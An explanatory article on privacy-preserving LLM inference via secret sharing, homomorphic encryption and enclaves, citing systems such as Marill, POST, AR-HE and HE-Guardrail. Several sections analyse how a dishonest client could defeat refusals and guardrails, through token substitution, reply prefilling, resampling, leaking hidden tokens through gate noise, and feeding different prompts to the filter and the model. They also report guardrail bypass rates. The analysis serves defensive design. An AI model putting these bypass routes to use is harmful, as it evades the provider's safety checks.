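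### Splitting a number into shares

The basic tool is additive secret sharing, which splits a secret number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The sum wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Real systems use a power of two as the limit, but 100 makes worked examples easier to follow.

Suppose the client's secret is 12. The client draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 77, keeps it as its share and sends 35 to the server. The shares add up to 112, which wraps around to 12. The server learns nothing about the secret from the 35, because every possible secret gives 35 for exactly one of the hundred equally likely draws.

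The parties can do some arithmetic without exchanging any messages:

| Operation | Client | Server | Shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the secret | 3 × 77 = 231 → 31 | 3 × 35 = 105 → 5 | 36 |
| Add a second secret, 7, split into 30 and 77 | 77 + 30 = 107 → 7 | 35 + 77 = 112 → 12 | 19 |

Multiplying by a number that only the server knows, such as one of the model's weights, uses homomorphic encryption. Suppose the weight is 4. The server multiplies its share, 35, by 4 and gets 140, or 40. The client encrypts its share, 77, and sends it to the server. The server multiplies this by 4, which gives 308, or 8, then subtracts a random mask, say 50, and sends the result back, still encrypted. The client decrypts it and gets 58 (8 − 50 = −42, which wraps to 58), and the server adds the mask to its 40 to get 90. The new shares, 58 and 90, add up to 148, or 48, which is 4 × 12. The mask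 keeps the client from working out the weight, and the server never sees the 77.

### Running a model on shares

Most of a language model's work is multiplying long lists of numbers by weights, which the parties can do as above. Steps such as softmax are harder because they involve comparisons and divisions, and a party holding a share of 35 cannot tell whether the secret is larger than 50. For these steps the parties use oblivious transfer, in which one party picks an item from the other's list without revealing which item it picked or seeing the rest. By combining many such transfers, they can compute a comparison and end up with shares of the answer. The harder steps typically need more than a hundred rounds of messages, according to *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces POST.

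*CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that alternates between the two methods. The server multiplies encrypted numbers by its weights, masks the result and sends it to the client. The client decrypts the masked result and keeps it as one share, while the server keeps the mask as the other. After the comparisons, the client encrypts its share again and the server adds its own. The client therefore takes part in every layer but sees only masked numbers. At the end, it receives the server's share of the result and can read the next token or, in some designs, the whole next-token distribution, while the token stays hidden from the server.

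### What it costs

In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), Rathee, Li and colleagues reported how much time and communication the best system of the time needed. MPC, or multi-party computation, is the general name for these methods. With a model of 137 million parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the system took 23 seconds and exchanged 15.9 gigabytes of messages to produce the first token of the reply. The researchers expected a model with 7 billion parameters to need about 6.5 minutes and 240 gigabytes.

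The most recent overview, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), reviews 62 systems. The table gives its figures for generating one token. Some systems use a helper, either a third computer that shares the work or a trusted dealer that hands out random numbers in advance.

| System | 7–13 billion parameters (measured) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
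|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, client and server only | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |
| PUMA, three computers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| SIGMA, with a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |

SIGMA's times exclude the dealer's preparation, which produces 255 to 419 gigabytes of data for every query at the smaller sizes. Differences of this kind are so common that Das and colleagues found directly comparable results for only one of 1,891 pairs of systems. The table therefore should not be read as a ranking. But an ordinary server produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so every result in the table is thousands of times too slow for conversation.

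Progress continues, but too slowly to close such a gap. *CryptoGen* cut the time per token on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 4.4 to 7.6 compared with an older system, mainly by storing earlier results in encrypted form instead of recomputing them. *FuseFSS* (2026) took about 26% less time than SIGMA on BERT-large, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, in a setting with two servers and advance preparation. The largest model anyone has run under conventional protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

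### Marill: the client runs the public layers

Many companies fine-tune an open model on private data. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the whole model becomes secret and must run under slow secure computation. Marill, a system by Rathee and colleagues, fine-tunes only the top layers. The lower layers stay identical to the public version, so the client runs them on its own machine at normal speed.

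All the public layers must come before the private ones. Once the computation uses a private weight, neither party may see the result, so a later public layer would still need the secure protocol. Leaving half of the 26 layers of a 3-billion-parameter model public roughly halved inference time and network traffic. Marill also shrinks some of the private multiplications and merges parts of the attention mechanism. Together, these changes made secure inference 3.6 to 11.3 times faster and typically kept more than 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on coding, chat and translation.

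A reply takes shape like this:

1. The server enters its private weights into the secure computation.
2. The client runs the public layers on the prompt and enters the result, called a hidden state, as its own secret input.
3. The secure computation runs the private layers and gives the client the first token.
4. The client runs the public layers on that token, enters the new hidden state and receives the next token. This step repeats until the reply is complete.

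The client has to see each token as it appears, because it can't run the public layers on a token it doesn't know. Because the client also has to feed each token back, it can choose which one to send.

### What the specification allows

Cryptographers often define security by imagining a trusted referee, called an ideal functionality, who takes both parties' secrets, does the computation and announces only the permitted results. A protocol is secure if nobody can learn more from its messages than from the referee.

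In Rathee and colleagues' specification, a referee receives the prompt from the client and the weights from the server. To get each token after the first, the client submits a token, which the referee adds to the text before returning the next one. The specification does not require the submitted token to be the one the referee just returned. Rathee and colleagues write that the client may "choose the latest token", which is no problem in the semi-honest setting because the client follows the protocol there.

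The specification is meant to describe what any secure inference protocol for these models guarantees, not just Marill. If it does, the client can substitute tokens under many of these protocols. A security proof based on such a specification can't rule out token substitution, because the referee would accept the substitute too.

A client could therefore attempt a jailbreak by discarding a token that begins a refusal and submitting a different one. It would know less than a dishonest LatticeGen client, which sees full distributions, because Marill's referee returns only a single token. But the provider would have no text to inspect, not even text mixed with decoys, and could not enforce a ban on prefill.

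Few researchers in this field consider dishonest parties. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four allow for malicious ones. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a malicious party that refuses to send data, which stops the inference but leaves the data private.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

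Rathee and colleagues sketch a repair for malicious clients, which uses two standard tools.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the token is "sorry". Software combines it with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. This fingerprint is the commitment. It hides the token because someone who doesn't know the random number can't test guesses. If the token were hashed alone, a server could hash all 32,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and look for a match. The commitment also binds whoever opens it to the original token. To claim that the token was "sure", a client would have to find a random number that gives "sure" the same fingerprint, which is infeasible.

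*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains that in a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, the prover wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and the prover says whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours will always answer correctly. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red. Practical systems use algebra instead of balls and can prove statements about long computations.

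The repair needs a kind called a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover actually knows the secret in question. If y is a token, r a random number, c a commitment and h a hidden state, the client has to prove that it knows a y and an r for which

c = Commit(y, r) and h = PublicLayers(y)

The server sees c and the proof, but not y.

### The repair, step by step

1. When the client enters the hidden state for the prompt, it also proves that this state came from a real sequence of tokens of the appropriate length.
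2. Each time the secure computation produces a token, it also produces a commitment to that token and gives the client the random number used. (The server presumably receives the commitment as well, since it needs something to check the next proof against.)
3. When the client enters the hidden state for that token, it proves that the state matches the commitment.
4. If either proof fails, the protocol stops.

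The referee changes accordingly. It now remembers the token it last returned and ends the session if the client hands in anything else.

The first proof guards against a separate attack, in which a client enters a hidden state that no text would produce. Rathee and colleagues fear that such a state might reveal something about the private weights, but they don't know whether such states exist for every model. If they do, they might also make a model give replies that no written prompt could elicit, though that is speculation.

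The repair also works only if the underlying protocol already withstands malicious parties, and ordinary secret sharing does not. In the example above, a client that holds 77 can add 1 to it, which changes the secret from 12 to 13 without the server detecting it. Protocols for malicious parties add checks that catch such changes, but the checks add substantial overhead.

Rathee and colleagues write the hidden state as a function of the latest token alone. This seems to be an omission, because a language model's hidden state normally depends on the earlier tokens too. A working version would probably have to tie every proof to the whole text so far. Otherwise, a client might keep the latest token unchanged but alter its record of the earlier ones.

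### Whether anyone has built it

Rathee and colleagues describe the fix in words in an appendix, but report no implementation or estimate of its overhead. All their measurements are for semi-honest parties.

Several systems built for a related problem, proving that a server ran a model correctly, give a rough idea of how long a proof would take. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents one of them, an earlier one, zkLLM, needs about 30 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a proof for the lower half of a 7-billion-parameter model would take a little under two minutes for a 1,024-token prompt. A user's own computer would be slower. Another system, zkGPT, takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because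 of better hardware, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak the text that the client wants to hide.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, a newer card, to produce a proof for one token from a 400-billion-parameter model after a 1,024-token prompt. Checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

The comparison is loose because in zkLLM the server does the proving and hides its weights, whereas Marill's client would have to prove something about public weights and hidden text, and link each proof to the shares it enters. Still, minutes per proof would be comparable to the 832 seconds that BumbleBee needs for a single token. The proofs may well add less overhead than the switch to a protocol that withstands malicious parties.

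At least one later design, Wei, Chen and colleagues' *Gecko* (2026), has the same gap. The client runs a public model on an image or a sound recording and sends the encrypted result to the server, which classifies it with a small private model in 0.4 to 2.2 seconds. Wei, Chen and colleagues assume that the client sends only honest encodings of real inputs, and place altered encodings outside their scope. This matters less for a classifier, which has no refusals to get around, but a text generator built the same way would have the same problem.

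### POST: a public model drafts, the private model checks

Marill reduces the resources needed to generate each token. POST instead produces several tokens per pass, by adapting speculative decoding to secure computation. This helps because processing several tokens together takes only slightly longer than processing one. When Li and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model securely, processing eight tokens at once took 1.2 times as long as processing one, and sixteen took 1.5 times as long. Much of the time is spent waiting for messages to cross the network, and the number of messages hardly depends on how many tokens they carry. Encrypted data also travel in blocks with room for 8,192 numbers, and a single token fills only a quarter of a block in this model.

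Each pass has four steps:

1. The client drafts several tokens with a small public model and keeps that model's probabilities, q.
2. The two parties run the private model securely on the whole draft, which gives them shares of its probabilities, p.
3. They apply the usual acceptance rule to each draft token, and only the client learns where the first rejection falls.
4. The client receives the private model's distribution for that position and samples the replacement. If there was no rejection, it samples one extra token.

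The acceptance rule normally requires dividing p by q, which is slow on secret shares. Li and colleagues avoid the division by having the client draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiply it by q(x) on its own machine. The parties then only have to compare the result with p(x), and they reject the token if r · q(x) ≥ p(x). With the earlier figures of 0.60 for q and 0.01 for p, the token is still accepted one time in sixty. With this and a second shortcut, checking eight tokens took 1.45 seconds instead of 28.26. For comparison, a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna took 8.67 seconds.

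The check relies on draft tokens, probabilities and random numbers that the client supplies, so it binds only an honest client.

In the standard secure decoding that Li and colleagues use as their baseline, the client already receives the private model's distribution and samples every token itself, so POST did not introduce this freedom.

The gain in speed depends on how often the private model accepts the drafts. Li and colleagues raised the acceptance rate by training the public model to imitate the private one on non-sensitive text. About a million tokens were enough, which they estimated would cost roughly $10. The table shows the range over four tasks (database queries, school maths, Python code and questions about finance) for the larger of the two public models in each pairing.

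| Private model | Public model | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-160M | 30–58% | 59–69% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | T5-efficient-base | 30–58% | 62–80% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | FLAN-T5-base | 64–82% | 75–84% |

Across all the pairings, acceptance rates after training ranged from 52% to 84%, and POST ran 2.1 to 6.0 times faster than standard secure decoding. The sixfold speedup looks a little optimistic. If each token were accepted independently of the others, an 84% rate and a sixteen-token draft would yield about 5.9 tokens per pass, and such a pass takes longer than an ordinary one. A sixfold speedup is possible only if accepted tokens tend to come in runs, which is plausible because some stretches of text are much easier to predict than others.

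Even with these gains, POST is slow. Vicuna has 32 layers, so a pass with eight draft tokens takes more than four and a half minutes on the faster of the two networks that Li and colleagues simulated. At the acceptance rates in the table, that comes to between one and a half and two minutes per token.

### What the repair would and would not stop

Rathee and colleagues designed their repair to protect the weights and to keep a client from diverting the generation. They don't discuss jailbreaks. The points below are analysis of the design, and no one has tested them.

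If the proofs worked as described, the repair would prevent token substitution. A client that received the first word of a refusal could only continue from that word or stop. Refusal training would then work about as well as it does in ordinary hosting, even though the provider couldn't read the conversation.

A client could still abandon the session and start again to try for a different first token. In the earlier example, where the response has a 1% chance of opening with an answer rather than a refusal, the client would need a hundred attempts on average, which would take about 23 hours at BumbleBee's speed. The server can count these attempts without reading them. Greedy decoding would prevent this approach, because the same prompt would give the same first token each time.

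The provider still cannot see a harmful prompt. The first proof shows only that the prompt consists of real tokens, which is also true of a request for help with a weapon. Any jailbreak that works through wording alone would therefore work here. No guardrail would catch it, and the provider would have no transcript to examine afterwards. Stopping it would require a filter that can run on encrypted or secret-shared text.

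The repair also still lets the client prefill the assistant's reply. The client prepares the entire prompt, including the markers, so it could add the marker that opens the assistant's turn and a few words of a compliant reply. The first proof would accept this prompt because it is still a real sequence of tokens. The commitments wouldn't prevent this, because they cover only tokens that the secure computation has generated.

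To close this gap, the client would also have to prove that the prompt has the required form. The proof could show that the prompt begins with the provider's instructions, that the user's part contains no reserved markers, and that the text ends exactly where the assistant's turn begins. These checks are much simpler than a proof about billions of weights, so they should add little overhead.

Multi-turn conversations are harder to handle because the prompt legitimately contains earlier replies. The client could keep the commitments from those replies and prove that the quoted text matches them. The server would have to store its own copies of the commitments or sign them. Anthropic's check on returned reasoning blocks serves a similar purpose, but Anthropic's server can read the conversation.

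Extending the repair to POST would take more work because POST's client samples tokens itself, which leaves the secure computation no final choice to commit to. The sampling would first have to move inside the secure computation. Li and colleagues mention a simpler rule that would suit this change, in which the private model draws its own token and accepts the draft token only if the two match. They rejected the rule because it accepts fewer drafts, so a version of POST that binds dishonest clients would lose some of the speed POST was meant to provide.

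The danger is small for now. Marill's private model is a fine-tuned version of an open model, which anyone who wants harmful text can download and run without safeguards or delay. Token substitution would matter more if a provider offered a closed, highly capable model this way, but that is impractical at a projected 13 hours per token for a model with 405 billion parameters.

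## Encrypted inference and HE-Guardrail, a filter that works on encrypted text

In Marill and POST, the client takes part in the computation and handles every token of the reply. Homomorphic encryption can make both unnecessary. The client encrypts its prompt, the server runs the whole model on encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the finished reply. The provider chooses the tokens, as in ordinary hosting, but it can't read them, so its usual guardrails don't work. HE-Guardrail, which Min and colleagues introduced in September 2026, runs guardrails on the encrypted text.

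### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 systems that run language models this way, with up to 8 billion parameters. All of them use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, describe a CKKS ciphertext as a pair (a, b), where

b = −a·s + m + e

Here m is the number to hide, s is the client's secret key, a is a random number and e is a small random error. To decrypt, the client computes a·s + b, which leaves m + e. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as in secret sharing.

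Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the key is 7. The client multiplies its numbers by 100 to avoid fractions, so 1.20 becomes 120 and 2.50 becomes 250. It draws errors of 1 and −2.

| | a | b | 7a + b | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20, encrypted | 345 | 706 | 121 | 1.21 |
| 2.50, encrypted | 618 | 922 | 248 | 2.48 |
| Sum of the two | 963 | 628 | 369 | 3.69 |
| First number times 3 | 35 | 118 | 363 | 3.63 |

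The server can compute the last two rows without the key, by adding the pairs or by multiplying both parts of one pair by 3. The answers differ slightly from the true values, 3.70 and 3.60, because the errors add up too. The scheme needs these errors because without them, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key. In real systems, a, b and s are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers.

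*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted input. The client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and encrypts the embeddings. It sends these to the server along with evaluation keys, which let the server multiply two encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted.

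A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it, a step called bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat's AR-HE system, a refreshed ciphertext lasts for 13 multiplications. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

### Why comparisons need approximation

Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, such as 3x − x³. A language model also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots, and a guardrail compares a score with a threshold. The server replaces each of these operations with a polynomial that approximates it over a chosen interval. Comparisons are especially hard to approximate because the result jumps at the threshold, while a polynomial changes smoothly.

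One way to approximate the jump is to apply the same polynomial repeatedly. The polynomial (3x − x³)/2 moves numbers between 0 and 1 towards 1, and numbers between −1 and 0 towards −1. Eight rounds take 0.1 to 0.998, but take 0.01 only to 0.25. More rounds would help, but some inputs will always be too close to zero for a clear answer. HE-Guardrail uses three steeper polynomials in a row, of degrees 15, 27 and 29.

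Wide intervals also require more computation, because the polynomial degree needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the interval's width, by a standard bound in the open-source Llama paper. Language models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest, so the interval has to be wide. Park and colleagues shrink these outliers by adding fixed tokens at the start of the input and by rotating the model's internal numbers, which spreads one large value over many positions.

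*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that functions of this kind take up more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token. Its system uses a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which can look up answers in a table, for some of this work. A softmax over 1,024 numbers, for example, needs many exponentials but only one division. Computing the exponentials in CKKS and looking up the division in TFHE cut the softmax's time from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds.

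### A server that picks tokens it cannot read

Most encrypted systems leave the choice of each token to the client. AR-HE, which dates from October 2026, is the first to run the whole generation loop on the server. For each token, the server does the following:

1. It runs the model on the encrypted text so far, which gives encrypted logits.
2. It repeatedly sharpens the logits until the largest is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.
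3. It multiplies this list by the model's table of embeddings, which gives the embedding of the chosen token.
4. It adds the embedding to the encrypted text and keeps a copy of the list for the client.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings (2, 5), (1, 4) and (3, 3), choosing the second gives 0 · (2, 5) + 1 · (1, 4) + 0 · (3, 3) = (1, 4). The server does the same multiplications whichever token is chosen, so they don't reveal the choice to the server.

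The client is offline from when it sends the prompt until the reply is complete, so it can't discard a refusal or substitute another token. Refusal training should therefore work about as well as in ordinary hosting. Kanpak and Unat estimate that letting the client choose each token would save only 2.2% of the server's time per token, and would keep the client online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small.

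The server may also be able to block prefills, though nobody has tested this. The length of the encrypted prompt is visible to the server, so it can add the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the end of the prompt, even though it can't check whether the prompt already ends with the start of a compliant reply. The client's opening would then belong to an earlier message, and the model would begin its own reply after the marker.

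In AR-HE, the server can't recognise the end token, so the client and server have to fix the length of the reply in advance. The approximations can also make the server choose the second-likeliest token when the top two are nearly tied. Kanpak and Unat tried prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens on a very small model and found one wrong token, at a length of 48. If refusing and answering were almost equally likely, such an error could in principle turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse. But their models had random weights, so the experiments provide no evidence about refusals.

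What the provider loses is inspection, so it can't run an ordinary guardrail or have a person review a suspicious conversation.

### Current speeds

Encrypted inference has sped up quickly. On one H100, the open-source implementation took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds with the same model, prompt length and card, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. It automatically works out how to divide the computation among the cards.

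Processing the prompt happens only once, whereas the cost of generating a token recurs throughout the reply.

| System | Model | Hardware | Prompt | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |
| Kanpak and Unat (projected) | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | – | at least 1,569 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | – | 5.2–6.8 minutes |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |

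The systems are hard to compare. *Cachemir* reports less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, but Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Cachemir*, measured 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token when they rebuilt its method in their own software.

Park and colleagues reach 33 seconds on a 4,096-token input by having the client encrypt only the last 128 tokens. This suits a user who wants to hide a few personal details in a long, harmless document. The provider can also check the unencrypted part with an ordinary guardrail, but an attacker would naturally put the harmful text in the encrypted part.

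Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is about four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, which they consider impractical for many interactive uses. At Yu and colleagues' fastest rate, a 200-token reply would take about 17 hours.

### An encrypted gate

A guardrail normally gives a score and blocks the prompt if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Min and colleagues do the same with encrypted numbers. If p is the guardrail's score, with higher values meaning safer, and δ is the threshold, the server computes

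g = (1 + sign(p − δ)) / 2

using the polynomials described earlier in place of the sign function. The result, called the gate, is close to 1 for a prompt that the guardrail accepts and close to 0 for one that it rejects. It stays encrypted, so the server can't use it to decide whether to send the reply. Instead, the server mixes two replies:

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

Y is the model's reply and R is a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Each token is a list of zeros with a single 1, as in AR-HE. The client receives Y when g is 1 and R when g is 0. The server therefore generates the full reply to a harmful prompt and then withholds it, without its operator knowing that either has happened.

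### Why the client receives noise

An approximate gate is rarely exactly 0. Min and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The model's next token is the first, so Y = (1, 0, 0, 0). The refusal's next token is the fourth, so R = (0, 0, 0, 1). If g is 0.01, the mixture without noise is

(0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

Ordinary software would pick the largest entry and display the refusal. But the client can see all four numbers and tell from the 0.01 which token the guardrail was meant to hide. The client could read the whole reply by doing this at every position.

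The server therefore adds random noise, multiplied by 1 − g so that it disappears when the guardrail accepts the prompt. With noise of (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client gets roughly

(0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94)

The fourth entry is still the largest, so the refusal is intact. The third entry is now the second largest, and it is unrelated to the hidden token.

This works when g is close to 0. If a prompt scored close enough to the threshold to make g 0.4, the same noise would give about (0.47, −0.05, 0.09, 0.57). The software would still display the refusal, but the first entry would clearly reveal the hidden token. HE-Guardrail's polynomials are steep, so few prompts should score this close to the threshold by accident, but an attacker might look for them. The server could narrow this range of scores by sharpening the gate further, but that would require more computation.

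Another possible weakness is that an attacker could send the same prompt many times. The server draws fresh noise each time, so if the model always gives the same reply to that prompt, averaging the responses would cancel out the noise. With a gate of 0.01 and noise of about 0.1, this would take on the order of thousands of requests. The server can count requests without reading them, and encrypted inference is currently too slow for this attack to be practical. Min and colleagues don't test either weakness.

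### Three guardrails

HE-Guardrail is a general method, and Min and colleagues tried it with three existing guardrails.

Llama Guard 3, the version tested, has 8 billion parameters and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Under encryption, the server only has to subtract the logit of "unsafe" from that of "safe" and compare the result with zero.

JBShield uses the main model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, a list of 4,096 numbers. The provider computes two directions from example prompts in advance. One runs from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, and the other from plainly harmful prompts towards jailbreaks. JBShield blocks a prompt only if the internal state aligns closely enough with both directions. Measuring the angles requires an inverse square root, which the server approximates.

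GradSafe computes how the model's weights would have to change to make a fixed compliant reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar changes in certain weights, so GradSafe compares a new prompt's changes with those of known harmful prompts. The server has to run the model backwards under encryption, but it never applies the changes, so the weights can stay unencrypted.

JBShield and GradSafe need access to the model's internals, so an outside company that can only send prompts to the model can't use them. A provider that runs its own model has this access even when the internal values are encrypted.

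Min and colleagues left out guardrails that check the finished reply because they would make users wait longer. This makes harm hidden behind an innocent-looking prompt more likely to get through.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which ran on one H200 graphics card while the guardrail ran on another. The attacks were 2,215 prompts or conversations of six types, and a separate classifier judged whether the replies were harmful. The tests also included 1,805 harmless prompts to check for wrong refusals, 1,000 of them from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke such refusals.

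### Faithful copies of weak guardrails

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their unencrypted versions for 99.7% of prompts. Some of the attacks used text automatically optimised to confuse the model, which could have pushed values outside the intervals where the polynomials are accurate. This apparently happened rarely, if at all, but nobody had optimised the prompts to cause it.

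However, the guardrails stopped few successful attacks. The averages in the table give each of the six attack types equal weight.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Attack prompts let through | Multi-turn attacks let through | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 38.7% | 98.5% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 77.0% | 99.2% | 0.06% |
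| GradSafe | 10.8% | 62.3% | 99.8% | 0.17% |

In absolute numbers, the model alone gave about 297 harmful replies. Llama Guard prevented about 70 of them, GradSafe about three and JBShield none.

The guardrails blocked many attack prompts, but mostly ones that the model would have refused anyway. GradSafe blocked 96% of the prompts from an attack called AutoDAN, but the model had answered only 2% of them harmfully without it, and GradSafe lowered that to 1%. The attacks that get past refusal training may be the ones that look least harmful, which would also make them harder for a guardrail to catch. Llama Guard did much better on GCG, one of the attacks that use optimised text, lowering its success rate from 13% to 2%.

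The three guardrails barely reduced the success rate of the multi-turn attack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages. The attack succeeded in 16.3% of 600 conversations without a guardrail and in at least 16.2% with each guardrail. Min and colleagues call for encrypted guardrails that can assess a whole conversation, but note that this is difficult even for unencrypted ones.

Since encryption changed so few decisions, a better guardrail would probably keep most of its accuracy under encryption. Its steps would have to be ones that polynomials can approximate with little computation. A very small classifier on the model's internal state, like the one in Wu and colleagues' system, might be a good candidate.

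### What the guardrails cost

None of the guardrails made users wait longer. The server can start each one while it processes the prompt or soon afterwards, and the guardrail finishes long before the 200-token reply does, mainly because encrypted generation is so slow. If a reply takes hours, a guardrail can also take hours without adding to the wait.

The main drawback of these filters is that they need more hardware. Llama Guard used about 140 gibibytes of extra memory, nearly the full capacity of an H200 GPU. GradSafe used about 110, because running the model backwards requires storing many intermediate values, and JBShield used only about 5. Llama Guard can instead share ciphertexts with the main model, which needs no extra memory but halves the number of requests the server can handle together, from sixteen to eight.

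JBShield, the guardrail that needs the least computation, prevented no harmful replies. Llama Guard was the only one that made a clear difference, but it needs about as much computation as a second copy of the model. It also refused more harmless prompts than the other guardrails did. Its rate of 1.83% is tolerable, but the provider can't read the refused prompts to find out what went wrong, so it would have to rely on users to report mistakes.

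### Clients that break the protocol

Min and colleagues assume that a malicious client can choose any prompt but follows the protocol. A client that broke the protocol would have further options, depending on the system.

Llama Guard needs its own instructions around the prompt, so its input differs from the main model's. A client that prepares both inputs could send a harmless prompt to Llama Guard and a harmful one to the main model. The server could prevent this by building both inputs from a single encrypted prompt. JBShield and GradSafe don't have this problem, because they work from the main model's computation.

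As in Marill, a client could also enter numbers that don't correspond to any token, which might mislead both the guardrail and the model. The proofs that Rathee and colleagues sketched would address this.

Finally, HE-Guardrail checks only the prompt, so it works only if the server chooses the tokens that follow. In a system like *Cachemir*, where the tokens come from outside the encrypted computation, a client could get a harmless prompt past the filter and then feed in a harmful request as if it were the model's reply.

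### No record of blocked attempts

In ordinary hosting, the provider can see when its filter blocks a prompt and can then suspend the account. With HE-Guardrail, the gate stays encrypted and the server does the same work whether or not the prompt is blocked, so the provider never learns that anyone attempted a jailbreak. The attacker can still find out whether the attempt succeeded by decrypting the result.

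An attacker can therefore keep rewording a request. If each version had the average chance of success from Min and colleagues' tests and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 90% without a guardrail (1 − 0.89²⁰) and 77% with Llama Guard (1 − 0.929²⁰). In practice, some requests are much harder than others. A provider that could see the blocked attempts might close the account after the first few.

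The provider still knows which account sent a request, when it was sent and how long the prompt was. It can limit the number of requests, but this also affects honest users. Encrypted inference is currently slow enough to have a similar effect, since 20 replies at 17 hours each would take two weeks. This protection will weaken as encrypted inference gets faster.

The client could decrypt the gate and report its value to the provider. But a dishonest client would report that every prompt had passed, so the provider would need proof that the report was true. The client would also have to round the decrypted value before reporting it, because an attacker can use exact decrypted results to recover a CKKS key.

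Honest users would lose some privacy even if the reports were truthful. With Llama Guard's error rate, someone who sent 100 harmless prompts would have about an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. A provider would therefore have to wait for many reports before acting, and it couldn't read the prompts to check whether the alarms were justified. Counting blocked attempts inside a secure enclave, where the guardrail can read the text but the server's operator cannot, would be simpler.

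## Secure enclaves that keep decoding and filtering on the server

Encrypted inference can take hours to produce a short reply. A secure enclave gives similar privacy at close to normal speed, because the model works on unencrypted text in a part of the machine that the operator can't inspect. Software in the enclave can also run the whole generation loop, so the client only sends a prompt and receives a reply. But users have to trust the chip makers.

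### Isolation, attestation and encryption

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a service. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

The processor blocks even the machine's own operating system from accessing the enclave's memory, and turns off the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run. Cloud companies often isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others) this way. Engineers call this a confidential virtual machine.

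Attestation lets an outsider check which program is in the enclave. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer or cloud company. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement, so a user who knows the right value can detect a substitute.

The measurement is of little use unless someone has examined the program it identifies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. An independent auditor can then read the code, compile it and publish the measurement that users should expect.

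A private request goes through these steps:

1. The enclave starts, and the hardware measures its program.
2. The enclave sends its attestation to a key server, which checks it and releases the key to the model's encrypted weights.
3. The client asks for the attestation and checks the signature and the measurement.
4. The client encrypts its prompt with a public key from the attestation. Only the enclave can decrypt the result.
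5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the generation loop and encrypts the reply.

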